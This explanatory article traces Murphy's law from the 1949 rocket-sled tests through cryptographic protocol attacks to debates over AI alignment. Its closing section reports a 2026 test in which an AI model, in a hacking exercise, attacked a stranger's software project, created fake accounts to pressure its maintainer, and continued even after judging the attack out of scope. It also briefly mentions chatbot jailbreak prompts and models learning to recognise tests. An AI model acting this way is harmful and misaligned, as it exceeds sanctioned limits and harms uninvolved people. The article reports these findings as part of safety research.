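# Murphy's law and the case that AI failures become near-certain over long deployment

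## The 1949 rocket-sled tests and the two meanings of Murphy's law

Murphy's law is the adage that anything that can go wrong will go wrong. Engineers usually trace it to rocket-sled tests that the US Air Force ran in the California desert in the late 1940s, and to Captain Edward A. Murphy Jr., whose sensors failed in one of them. People use the saying in two ways that are easily confused. Some treat it as advice to designers to expect every mistake and build so that it does no harm. Others treat it as a forecast that failure will come whatever anyone does. Both uses have defenders in current arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) safety, and the difference between them goes back to the people who ran the tests.

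### The deceleration tests

The project, MX981, set out to measure how much sudden deceleration a person can survive. For years the accepted limit had been 18 g, or 18 times the ordinary pull of gravity. In *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 1 of 4)*, Nick Spark cites David Hill, who ran the project's telemetry, as saying that designers built military aircraft around that figure. Some wartime incidents suggested that it was too low. If so, better seats and harnesses could save pilots whom designers had assumed would die. In 1955, Time's *Medicine* column described the purpose of the work as developing adequate harnesses.

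Northrop Aircraft built the apparatus under contract to the Aero Medical Laboratory at Wright Field in Ohio. A sled nicknamed the Gee Whiz ran on 2,000 feet of railway track at Muroc, the base the Air Force renamed Edwards in December 1949. Rockets drove the sled to speeds of up to 200 miles an hour, and hydraulic brakes then stopped it in under a second.

John Paul Stapp, the Air Force doctor in charge, meant to ride the sled himself, but the team first tested it with a 185-pound dummy named Oscar Eightball. On the dummy's first run, the main and emergency brakes both failed and the sled shot off into the desert. On another run, the dummy broke loose at 200 miles an hour and flew 700 feet. The team corrected the flaws that these runs exposed, and Stapp first rode the sled in December 1947, after 35 dummy runs. His first ride used a single rocket and subjected him to about 10 g. He then raised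 the force step by step, and in June 1951 he briefly endured 48 g, according to Edwards Air Force Base's *This week in Edwards history* (2018).

### How the gauges came to read zero

The sled already carried accelerometers, but people had begun to question their accuracy. Murphy, a development engineer at Wright Field, proposed taking the measurement from the rider's harness instead. George Nichols, Northrop's project manager, described the scheme to Spark in *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 2 of 4)*. Each of the two clamps that tightened the harness would carry strain gauges in two positions. A strain gauge is a sensor whose electrical resistance changes as the metal under it stretches, and engineers connect several of them in a circuit called a bridge. When the sled stopped, the load on the harness would bend the clamps, and engineers could calculate the force from the amount of bending.

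There are two ways to wire such a bridge. The right way measures bending, while the wrong way cancels out the signals from bending and measures the tension in the strap, which was useless for working out g. A miswired bridge still functions as a circuit, so the mistake is easy to miss until someone applies a known load.

By Nichols's account, Murphy was due back in Ohio the next day and wanted the gauges installed at once. Nichols asked to calibrate them first, but Stapp preferred to take a chance. A few hours later the team ran the sled with a chimpanzee aboard, and the gauges recorded a flat line at zero. Hill and a colleague, Ralph DeMarco, checked the wiring and found that it was backwards. The gauges worked after the team rewired and calibrated them.

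Nichols thought that whoever did the wiring had been remarkably unlucky, because he had an even chance of getting each gauge right and got all four wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of that was one in sixteen. They were probably not independent, though, because a single omission in the instructions can reverse every gauge. According to *The Fastest Man on Earth (Part 4 of 4)*, Murphy admitted in a later radio interview, which his son passed on to Spark, that he had supplied accurate drawings without telling the builders that the gauges had to face in one direction only.

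### The rival accounts

Witnesses disagree about what Murphy said when he learned of the failure, and about whom he said it. Nichols gave his version in a letter that Arthur Bloch printed at the front of his 1977 book of Murphy's laws. In the letter, as reproduced in Meaningful Maths' *Murphy's Law* (2023), Murphy complains about one technician back at the laboratory, and Nichols names the remark Murphy's law. In a conversation with Spark decades later, Nichols shared the credit with the whole Northrop team and said that Murphy's readiness to blame an underling had annoyed them.

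In Murphy's own, gentler account, he takes part of the blame, and Stapp gives the law its name by calling the episode a good candidate for Murphy's law. Murphy's son Robert denied that his father had campaigned for credit, and told Spark that Nichols was "a self-tainted source" who regretted that the law was not named after him.

The New York Times obituary of Stapp in November 1999, quoted in the Slate column *Murphy's Law: A Chatterbox Investigation*, gave the public another version. In it, Murphy designed the whole harness and fitted all sixteen of its sensors the wrong way round. He responded with a general principle about human error rather than a complaint about a colleague.

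| | Nichols | Hill | Murphy | 1999 obituary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sensors | Four | Four | Six | Sixteen |
| On the sled | A chimpanzee | Stapp, by implication | Stapp | Stapp |
| Who made the error | Murphy or his assistant in Ohio | A Northrop assistant at the track | The builders, working from Murphy's incomplete instructions | Murphy |
| Murphy's remark | "If there is any way to do it wrong, he will" | "If there's any way they can do it wrong, they will" | "I didn't cover every possibility" | If one way of doing something leads to catastrophe, someone will choose it |
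| Who named the law | Nichols (letter) or the team (interview) | Hill did not know | Stapp | No one named |

The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, also gives the number of sensors as sixteen in its entry *Murphy's Law*, but none of the three participants put it above six, so sixteen is the least reliable figure. The project, its purpose and Stapp's rides are well documented, and the participants agree that reversed gauges produced a zero reading. Accounts of what was said, who was at fault and who named the law rest on memories recorded some thirty to fifty years later. Michael Quinion points out in World Wide Words' *Murphy's Law* (2003) that nobody had connected the law with this particular Murphy until the story came out in the 1970s.

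The name may be older than the accident. In 1951 the psychologist Anne Roe published an interview with a physicist who said he had "always liked Murphy's law" and had heard it from an architect. Archives identify the physicist as Howard Percy Robertson of the California Institute of Technology. Stephen Goranson (2009), in *"Murphy's law" interview, likely early 1949*, reports a letter of December 1948 in which Robertson offered to see Roe at any time in the next three months. Murphy reached Muroc only on 2 November 1949, according to a biography of Stapp that Goranson (2019) cites in *a podcast about "Murphy's Law"*. The letter doesn't establish when Robertson and Roe met, so the evidence is strong but not conclusive. If the dates hold, the phrase "Murphy's law" was in use before Murphy arrived at Muroc.

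The idea behind the joke is much older than the 1949 tests. The word history *Murphy's Law* (2022) traces "what can go wrong will go wrong" to the Economist of 1862, and reports that the stage magician Nevil Maskelyne applied nearly the same words to new tricks in 1908. Alfred Holt had written in an engineering journal of 1877–78 that whatever can go wrong at sea "generally does go wrong sooner or later".

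### Stapp's press conference

The best-known use of the law at Muroc is an answer that Stapp gave to a reporter, which Hill recalled as coming a few weeks after the gauges failed. The reporter asked why no one had suffered severe injury, or worse, in such dangerous tests. Stapp replied that "we do all of our work in consideration of Murphy's Law", and explained that the team had to think through all the possibilities before a run. In the version of the answer that Lieutenant Colonel Matt Wroten gives in *Murphy lives here*, the team worked out what could go wrong and then acted to counter it.

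No one has found a report of this press conference from the time. Jim Rader (1999), in *More "Murphy"*, searched the New York Times for 6 to 8 January 1950 and found nothing. He did find a Newsweek article on the project from that February, but it doesn't mention the law. Goranson relates that another researcher, Barry Popik, read the base newspaper up to 1959 and also found nothing. Stapp did like the phrase. Lloyd Mallan's book *Men, Rockets and Space Rats* (1955) records it as his favourite parody of a scientific law. So although the press conference is doubtful, the attitude attributed to Stapp is credible, and it fits what the team did with Oscar Eightball.

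The answer makes the project look better than it was. Wroten says the tests caused no deaths or serious injuries. No one died, but Time listed cracked ribs, several retinal haemorrhages and a right wrist that Stapp broke twice. If Nichols remembered correctly, Stapp also waived the calibration that would have caught the reversed wiring. The brakes and restraints had been through 35 runs with a dummy before a man depended on them, but the new gauges went straight into service.

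### A design rule and a prediction

Stapp used the law as a rule for people who build and test things. They should assume that someone will make every possible error, and then make each error impossible or harmless. The wording that best fits this rule is the one Murphy gave People magazine in 1983, which Today in Science History preserves. If a job can be done in more than one way and one of those ways ends in disaster, "somebody will do it that way". The remedy is to remove the disastrous method. The Jargon File gives the example of a two-pin plug that works only one way round. Uneven pins prevent people from inserting it the wrong way, whereas a symmetrical plug marked "this way up" relies on them to read the label.

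The reversed gauges show both halves of the rule. A connector that fitted only one way would have made the error impossible, but the error did little harm because other instruments on the sled recorded good data on the same run. Nichols drew the second lesson, taking the law to mean that one should check whether a system would still do its job if each part failed, and add a backup wherever it would not.

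Military aviation adopted the same reading. By 1956 the US Navy's safety magazine, *Approach*, had a regular column called "Murphy's Law", with the motto "If an aircraft part can be installed incorrectly, someone will install it that way". One entry described a jet that caught fire at 1,000 feet because a mechanic had placed a rubber sealing ring against the face of a fuel-control cover instead of in its groove. Other aircraft with the same engine had burned for the same reason. The magazine called such a mistake "a Murphy". The term makes sense only if the part's design is at fault as well as the mechanic, since if a ring can be installed in two places, someone will eventually install it in the wrong one.

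Engineers who accept the rule can still disagree about the remedy. Nichols recommended backups, but Holt, writing about steamships seventy years earlier, recommended simplicity. He thought too many parts were almost as bad as too few. He observed that emergency equipment rarely worked when the crew wanted it and that it distracted the engineer from the essentials.

The popular wording, "If anything can go wrong, it will", mentions no designer and offers no remedy. The 2003 Ig Nobel citation for Stapp, Murphy and Nichols, reprinted in Improbable Research's *The 100th birthday of Murphy* (2018), gave the design wording and then the popular one, joined by "in other words", but the two are different claims. The popular one is false as a prediction about any single occasion, since the rewired gauges worked and Stapp survived every ride. Earlier writers were more careful. Holt included the words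 "sooner or later", and the mathematician Augustus De Morgan wrote in 1866 that "what-ever can happen will happen if we make trials enough" (quoted in Goranson's *minor Murphy's Law note*, 2026). With that condition, the prediction becomes a serious claim about repeated trials.

People also find this prediction too easy to believe. The 1862 writer in The Economist said that a lawyer "sees only the failures" and so concludes that business as a rule fails. Anyone who collects accident reports for a living also sees only the failures, and may draw the same conclusion.

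Taken literally, even the popular wording applies only to things that can go wrong. On the designer's reading, the response is to remove the possible errors one by one, which works well when there are few of them, as with the two ways to wire a bridge circuit or insert a plug. The conclusion that failure will come whatever anyone does follows only if some ways to fail always remain and the system runs long enough for one of them to happen.

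The men behind the law disagreed about which reading was right. Nichols insisted the proper form was "If it can happen, it will", which Spark took as the hopeful version, reasoning that people can prevent what they can foresee. According to American Heritage's *Adage* (2026), Murphy complained that the public got his idea wrong. Yet when the radio interviewer read him the popular wording and asked if it was correct, Murphy answered, "I wouldn't say it's wrong."

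AI researchers have a similar disagreement about alignment, the task of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend. It matters most for superintelligence, an AI that would far outperform the best human minds in practically every field. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long warned that such a system could destroy humanity, argues that guarding against accidents is not enough. He borrows a contrast between a machine that suffers bad luck and one that faces an enemy from two computer-security researchers. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy instead uses Murphy's law as a prediction, and holds that an AI that runs for long enough will eventually make a disastrous mistake. Critics reject both arguments, partly because they disagree about what happens at deployment, when a system leaves testing and people put it to real use. Stapp's team could rewire the gauges and run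 the sled again, but the two sides disagree about whether the builders of a superintelligence could also try again after a failure.

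## Random and adversarial failure in "Programming Satan's Computer"

Yudkowsky borrows the contrast from *Programming Satan's Computer*, a 1995 paper by Ross Anderson and Roger Needham of the University of Cambridge. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which machines on a network confirm each other's identity and agree on secret keys. People kept finding errors in well-known protocols years after their publication, even though a protocol may consist of only two to five messages.

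Anderson and Needham argued that the reason is the presence of an opponent. In most engineering work, people assume that the computer is more or less good and that the program is probably fairly bad. This is Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong through bad luck and human error. A protocol designer has to assume that the computer is "thoroughly wicked", because the messages cross a network on which an opponent can alter them at will. Anderson and Needham called such a network Satan's computer, whose answers may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

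A failure is random if its trigger arises regardless of whether it does harm, as when a part wears out or a technician reverses a gauge. It is adversarial if it occurs because someone or something searched for the conditions that cause it. The same flaw can cause either kind of failure.

Satellite broadcasters already faced an opponent who controlled the network. When a customer stopped paying, the broadcaster sent the decoder a signal to disable the customer's card. Pirates replaced a chip in the decoder with one that blocked the signal. Attacks of this sort had cost the industry hundreds of millions of pounds.

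### A PIN that worked with any account

One of Britain's largest banks wanted to let customers withdraw limited sums at night, while its mainframes were busy with other work. It encrypted each customer's personal identification number (PIN), wrote the result on the card's magnetic strip and gave the cash machines a copy of the key. A machine could then check a PIN without connecting to a mainframe.

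A criminal with a card encoder discovered that nothing tied the PIN to the account number. He changed the account number on his own card to someone else's, typed his own PIN and withdrew the victim's money. He taught the trick to others. The bank moved to fully online processing after at least two criminal trials and some bad publicity.

The criminal succeeded without breaking the encryption, because the bank had kept the PIN secret but had not bound it to an account. Interbank standards drawn up after the bank built its system would have required that binding. Accidental damage to the strip was unlikely to reveal the gap, since it would have had to change one valid account number into another and leave the PIN intact.

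Most frauds took less ingenuity. The makers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of money on a token but forgot to protect the price per unit, so people could make tokens with a tiny price that kept a meter running almost forever. Surveys of banks and utility meters had found that most security failures came from design and management blunders like this one. Ordinary care would have prevented many of them, even with an opponent looking for weaknesses. Anderson and Needham were more interested in the remaining cases, where systems failed even though their designers had protected the right things with sound algorithms.

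### Lowe's attack, message by message

Needham had designed one of those cases himself. In 1978 he and Michael Schroeder proposed a way for two parties, conventionally called Alice and Bob, to confirm each other's identity using public-key encryption. Each person has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which only they hold and which decrypts the message.

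The exchange takes three messages. Alice sends Bob a fresh random number and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key. Bob replies with Alice's number and a fresh number of his own, encrypted with Alice's key. Only Bob could have read her number, so getting it back seems to prove to Alice that she has reached him. Alice then sends Bob's number back, encrypted with his key, and Bob concludes by the same reasoning that he is talking to Alice.

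In 1995 Gavin Lowe found that a third party, Charlie, could defeat this. Alice has to start a conversation with Charlie, who has a key like everyone else but is dishonest. The attack then takes six steps:

1. Alice sends Charlie her random number and her name, encrypted with Charlie's key.
2. Charlie decrypts the message, encrypts the contents again with Bob's key and sends them to Bob, who thinks that Alice is contacting him.
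3. Bob replies with Alice's number and his own, encrypted with Alice's key. Charlie intercepts the reply but can't read it.
4. Charlie forwards it to Alice unchanged. She finds her own number inside and takes the message for Charlie's answer.
5. Alice sends back the other number, which is really Bob's, encrypted with Charlie's key.
6. Charlie decrypts it, encrypts it with Bob's key and sends it on. Bob now believes that he is talking to Alice.

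Alice has in effect decrypted for Charlie the one message he could not read. Anderson and Needham compared the attack to the mathematician John Conway's trick for beating a grandmaster at postal chess. The player takes on two grandmasters at once, playing white against one and black against the other, and relays their moves between them.

Putting the parties' names inside the messages repairs the protocol. If Bob's reply in step 3 contained his name, Alice would see "Bob" in step 4 where she expected "Charlie", and stop. Charlie could not substitute his own name, because he would have to write a new reply containing Bob's number, which he doesn't yet know.

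A protocol that Denning and Sacco proposed in 1982 was also insecure because it left out a name. Alice signs a key and the current time with her private key, then encrypts the result for Bob, but the signed part doesn't mention Bob. He can remove the outer encryption, encrypt the signed part for Charlie and pose as Alice until the timestamp expires. Martín Abadi noticed this in 1994. The flaw that Lowe found went unnoticed for seventeen years, although Needham, Abadi and Michael Burrows examined the same protocol in 1989 and published a different weakness in it.

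Needham proposed repairing a login protocol by Woo and Lam by adding Alice's name to one message, but this was not enough. Charlie could still entice Alice to log on to his machine and get her to answer a challenge from Bob's machine, so the protocol had to include Bob's name as well.

### Why tests against chance faults miss such errors

Engineers test a network against accidents by losing, delaying and garbling messages. The Needham-Schroeder protocol handles such faults well. A lost message leaves the exchange unfinished, and a garbled one almost always decrypts to nonsense. In Lowe's attack, by contrast, every message is well formed, and Alice and Bob both follow the rules. The harm comes from interleaving two conversations, which someone has to do on purpose.

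If the random numbers are 128 bits long, the probability that a stray message contains Bob's exact number and completes the exchange by accident is 1 in 2^128, or about 3 × 10^-39. A billion random attempts every second since the Big Bang would have brought the total probability to about one in a trillion, whereas Charlie succeeds at the first attempt. De Morgan's rule about repeated trials still holds, but nobody could make enough attempts for it to matter. A clean record against accidents is therefore almost no evidence that a protocol will withstand someone who is looking for its flaws.

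Testers could play the opponent themselves, but Anderson and Needham wrote that "it is hard to simulate the behaviour of the devil". Testers would try the attacks they know, and the pair observed that every so often someone invents a new one.

### Proofs, rules of thumb and the Explicitness Principle

"Programming Satan's Computer" recommended two remedies, one of which was formal verification. This means stating a protocol and its goals in a precise language and then trying to prove that the protocol meets them. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had devised a logic for doing this. One of its rules is that if Alice believes she shares a key with Bob, and sees a message encrypted under that key, she may believe that Bob once sent it. To conclude that Bob still believes the message, she also needs grounds to believe that it is fresh. An analyst applies such rules step by step until the proof reaches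 the protocol's goals or can't continue.

The logic was simple and could not handle every protocol, but it had exposed more flaws than the more elaborate logics that followed it. Most of the work was writing the protocol down precisely, after which any bug was usually obvious. Anderson and Needham suspected that the method helped as much by making people think clearly as by its mathematics.

Their other remedy was to turn past mistakes into rules of thumb. For example, designers should know what each use of encryption is for, and should take care not to decrypt or sign things for an opponent, which Alice does in step 5. They saw a general rule behind these, the Explicitness Principle: "Robust security is about explicitness." A protocol's messages should state whatever names, types of data and evidence of freshness the receiver needs. Designers should also state their goals, their starting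 assumptions and any property of the algorithms that an attacker could use. A smartcard in a television decoder should identify the challenge it is answering, the customer, the programme, the decoder and the date, as well as supplying a key.

This advice can conflict with simplicity, the remedy Holt recommended for steamships. Many faulty protocols came from attempts to save computation, and leaving out a name makes a message shorter. Anderson and Needham claimed only that their rules were useful alongside proofs, not that they were necessary or sufficient.

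The paper ends with the hope that the "black art" of programming Satan's computer will help with the more common task of programming Murphy's, particularly in systems that must tolerate faults. There is good reason to expect this, because a machine that checks the name and time inside each message will reject forgeries as well as messages that the network has accidentally delivered late or to the wrong place. Precautions against accidents help much less against attackers, since those that handle lost and garbled messages did nothing to stop Lowe's attack.

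### What verification has achieved since 1995

The best-known trial of these remedies is version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that protects web traffic. The protocol's engineers had mostly patched earlier versions after someone announced an attack. That approach became untenable when many practical attacks appeared after 2011, so the engineers invited academics to analyse the new version before its release.

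*A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017) modelled a near-final draft of the protocol in Tamarin, a program that helps people prove security properties. The attacker in the model could intercept, replay, alter and delete any message, and could steal some of the keys. The model allowed any number of simultaneous connections, which matters because nobody can detect Lowe's attack by examining one conversation at a time. The work took about three months, and one of the automatic proofs ran to almost a million lines.

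They proved most of the properties they set out to check, including that the session keys stay secret. They also found that a client who sends a certificate to prove its identity can't tell whether the server has accepted it. The client might then send sensitive data that the server stores in an insecure log. The TLS engineers left this problem to application developers.

Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* set out the standard in August 2018. By the following April, Drucker and Gueron had published an attack on it in *Selfie*. Two machines that have agreed on a secret key in advance can use it instead of certificates to authenticate each other. *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019) explains that this seems safe because only those two machines know the key. But if a machine acts as both client and server, an attacker can reflect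 its own messages back to it, and it will accept itself as its partner. Drucker and Gueron traced the flaw to TLS not requiring explicit authentication of both parties in every message, which is much the same omission that Anderson and Needham had warned about 24 years earlier.

The published proofs did not cover keys agreed in this way. The people who found the attack did not use formal tools, and the UMBC talk abstract *Searching for Selfie Attack in TLS 1.3 with CPSA* suggests that earlier analysts may have missed it because they were not looking for one like it. A proof covers every attack within its assumptions, including ones nobody has thought of, but people still choose the assumptions. Still, the flaw affected one way of using the protocol and was found within a year, compared with twelve and seventeen years for the older errors. Proofs don't fully explain this difference, because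 far more researchers were examining TLS.

Verification has also exposed an error in the protocol by which 5G phones and networks agree on keys, as *It Takes a Village* (Basin, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes. The error let an attacker have one customer's usage billed to another, and the standards body fixed it. Most of the effort went into understanding the specification, much as Anderson and Needham had found. Yet few designers of network protocols use verification, which still takes considerable skill, time and money.

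### The December 2026 findings

The TLS proofs also assume what Cremers and colleagues call perfect cryptography, meaning that nobody can decrypt or sign a message without the right key. Anderson and Needham likewise assumed strong algorithms in their examples, and noted that real attackers rarely try to break an algorithm directly.

On 5 December 2026 the AI developers Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Ordinary use had not exposed them, and no proof about the order and content of messages could have.

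The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common families of public-key cryptography, is affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The companies have not confirmed this. The National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the discovery was new and valid but that criminals were unlikely to be able to exploit it (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

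Anthropic and OpenAI described the usual standard in cryptography: "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". This is a far better test than ordinary use because attackers search for flaws. But how much trust a system earns this way depends on how capable the attackers are, and a system that has defeated every human expert may still fail against a more capable attacker.

In this case the people who found the weaknesses reported them, and standards designed to resist quantum computers were ready as replacements. These standards rest on different mathematics and do not share the flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027, while Britain's timetable gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The new algorithms cannot protect messages copied before the change, and the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting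 encrypted information to decrypt once they can.

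## Yudkowsky's security argument and the dispute over whether AI is an adversary

Yudkowsky made his case in two fictional dialogues from 2017, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In both, Coral, a security professional, tries to persuade Amber, a philanthropist, that making software secure is a different job from making it work. Amber doubts this because programmers already have to stop their systems from doing things nobody expected, and she can't see why a break-in should be harder to prevent than a crash.

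Coral answers with a calculation. Suppose a program accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is about 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or roughly 10^2400. Suppose also that 10^100 of them make the program misbehave. Even with that many flaws, the probability that a random input hits one is only 10^100 / 10^2400, or 10^-2300. At a billion random inputs a second, the expected wait is 10^2291 seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. But an attacker who understands the program may find a bad input quickly, because they can work out where to look.

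The numbers are invented, but the Needham-Schroeder protocol also had a flaw that was much less likely to turn up by chance than through a deliberate search. Yudkowsky draws the contrast without using the phrase "Satan's computer" in either dialogue.

Amber concludes that the difficulty is facing an enemy who may be cleverer than the programmer. Coral calls this almost right but replies, "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." Any process that systematically selects for certain outcomes can push a system into states its designers never imagined. Examples include a criminal looking for a way into a bank and a program looking for the highest score. The pressure may come from outside or inside the system. This correction lets Yudkowsky apply the argument to AI without assuming that anyone wishes the system harm.

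Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares kept the comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI alignment shares the difficulties of computer security, space probes and nuclear reactors. The lesson they take from security is that cases ordinary use almost never reaches become the important ones when something intelligent is searching for them.

### Hiding passwords and not storing them

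The cryptographer Bruce Schneier uses "security mindset" to mean the habit of thinking about how to make things fail. Yudkowsky divides this habit into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining particular attacks and blocking each one. The harder part is finding the assumptions a system's safety depends on and removing as many as possible.

His main example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that an intruder will read the file, so they encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the disk, which means the intruder has to steal both. But the computer still has to recover each password to check it, and an intruder may be able to trick it into doing so. Hiding seven keys in seven places adds little, because someone who has read the file and the first key has probably found a way around the file system and can get the other keys the same way. The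 defences fail together, much as one missing instruction could have reversed all of Murphy's gauges.

Coral's solution is to store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash, so an intruder who steals the file can't log in with what it contains. As backups, Coral would also restrict access to the file, in case someone finds a way to break the hash, and mix random characters into each password before hashing it, in case a user has chosen a weak one.

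To find such assumptions, Coral suggests writing them down as plain facts. For example, an engineer could write that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, making it as unpredictable as 50 coin tosses, and that no attacker gets more than a trillion guesses. This is better than "nobody can guess the password", which is only a hope. There are about 1.1 × 10^15 such passwords, so a trillion guesses would find a particular one about once in 1,100 cases. The trillion-guess limit rests on further facts: the system accepts one guess per second on each connection, and an attacker keeps up fewer than 300,000 connections for less than a month, which comes to about 780 billion guesses. An engineer can check each of these figures and change the design if one looks doubtful.

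Yudkowsky wants to do the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He would replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with precise claims about what training can and can't produce. He drafts one such claim but admits that its wording is still too wishful. The dialogues therefore contain no finished AI counterpart to the method that works for passwords, which weakens the comparison as practical advice, though not as a warning.

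When Amber asks Coral to be reasonable, since people can't always get everything they want, Coral replies, "You think you're negotiating with me, but you're really negotiating with Murphy's Law." Yudkowsky uses the term more broadly than Anderson and Needham, for whom Murphy's computer was the easier one to program because nobody was trying to break it. He means whatever a system has to withstand, including attackers, and he treats those requirements as fixed. His usage is closer to Stapp's design rule than to the popular prediction, because Coral is telling Amber what a designer must do to have any chance of success.

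### What a fivefold improvement is worth

In the second dialogue, Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. Its head, Mr Topaz, intends to think about security once a prototype works. Coral considers the project hopeless and doesn't think the company can add security afterwards. Ordinary testing finds bugs that affect many users but misses holes that appear only when someone looks for them.

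Amber pleads that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be valuable. Coral replies that effort usually multiplies the odds rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000:1, advice that multiplies his odds of success by five improves them to 200,000:1 against, or a chance of about five in a million. The same fivefold gain would turn a 15% chance into about 47%, because odds of 15:85 would become 75:85.

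The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish a project's starting odds of success. Yudkowsky chose odds of a million to one against success for a man who dismisses every warning, and gives no data for the figure. Someone who thinks AI developers start with a 15% chance of success would conclude from the same formula that modest safety work is extremely valuable.

A reader who had worked for a fraud-prevention consultancy raised a different objection in the comments below *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. Banks lose money to fraud every year and stay in business, so they may be right not to buy every precaution that security experts recommend. Coral had already conceded part of this, saying that if software can't destroy anything important, its makers may as well release it and fix the bugs as they appear. The stricter standard is for systems whose first serious failure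 would be too damaging to recover from. The password example doesn't establish whether advanced AI is such a system.

### Attackers, training and the AI itself

The security argument applies to AI only if something is doing the searching. That could be a human attacker, the process that trains the AI, or the AI itself.

Both sides agree that human attackers matter. People constantly devise prompts that make chatbots break their rules. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, answered Yudkowsky's arguments at length in 2023 and estimated the chance of doom at about 5%. He accepted that some users would always devise such prompts, but denied that training has a comparable opponent.

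Developers train a neural network by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network so that it scores better on the training task. Pope argued that this procedure doesn't adapt to get around the developers' safety methods. In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because the attackers adapt. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, and Pope regarded that as very close to a solution. He added that parents instil values in children without a security mindset, and would do badly if they adopted one.

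Yudkowsky's correction about optimization answers part of this. Gradient descent can select for bad behaviour without a plan. If a flaw in the scoring rewards a bad habit, training will tend to strengthen the habit, even if it would be rare in a network chosen at random. But Pope is right that such a flaw is a weaker adversary than a criminal, because it stays where it is while developers look for it. The difference shrinks if developers keep retraining a model until it passes their safety tests, because they are then selecting for whatever passes, which could include an ability to recognise tests.

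Pope also thought machine learning was too strange for analogies with security or rocketry. Engineers can often swap components of a neural network without changing what it does, but a rocket with the wrong part fails, and a single wrong character can stop an ordinary program. If networks tolerate errors this well, small imperfections in their values might not matter much either.

This objection relies on tolerance of random errors, which is a poor guide to how a system behaves when someone searches for its weaknesses. Needham and Schroeder's protocol coped well with garbled messages but still let Charlie in. Pope himself observed that ChatGPT kept to its intended behaviour in the vast majority of ordinary conversations but quickly failed against a clever prompter. He replied that enough pain or hunger would make anyone act badly, but that people try to avoid such situations, and an AI that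 didn't want to be manipulated would do the same. That is a reasonable standard for an AI that already has good values, but it gives no assurance about other AIs.

Pope and Yudkowsky disagree less about the AI itself than they seem to. Pope agreed that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but denied that the mere possibility of one makes today's training a contest with an enemy. He concluded that developers should avoid creating hostile intelligences. Yudkowsky has the same aim. He argues that if an AI would hurt its makers on suddenly gaining unlimited power, they have already built something that is in some sense trying to hurt them and lacks only the means. He regards blocking its routes to harm one by one as ordinary paranoia, and writes instead, "You should fix that by making sure no search like that ever runs."

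Yudkowsky gives the example of a system that might improve itself overnight. When someone told him they thought it unlikely that an AGI could gain power so quickly, he replied that the design shouldn't depend on guessing the speed correctly. The system should stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer to check it, and it should use a new ability only after an operator has approved it. Requiring approval means that a slow or absent operator causes no harm, as they could if the system went ahead unless someone objected in time.

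Pope and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about how easily ordinary training produces an AI that searches for harmful options. Pope thought training on human data would usually avoid producing such an AI. Yudkowsky expects a powerful optimizer to find harmful options unless its makers understand it far better than anyone now does.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, put less weight on what training produces. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will have time to adapt. They would restrict what each system can access, monitor it, install fail-safes, and make institutions resilient enough to withstand the failures that still occur. Many of these measures are familiar from safety engineering and computer security.

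Coral approves of extra lines of defence but wouldn't rely on several weak ones. She describes an amateur who applies twenty home-made codes in sequence, assuming they can't all be breakable, and an NSA intern who breaks them all in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is strongest where failures are visible and survivable, because people can then learn which defences fail together and replace them. Yudkowsky worries about an AI capable enough to defeat all the defences the first time it tries.

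### The July 2026 test

Two sets of findings from October 2026 test these positions, because they concern harmful or unauthorised acts by AI models that no outsider had tampered with.

In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that such tests were deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters turned off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) found that no real-world harm resulted.

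The institute's researchers then replayed the episode in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They added up to sixteen clarifications to the model's notes, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four clarifications, when questioned separately, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would do harm. It still continued the attack in every run, even with all sixteen. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

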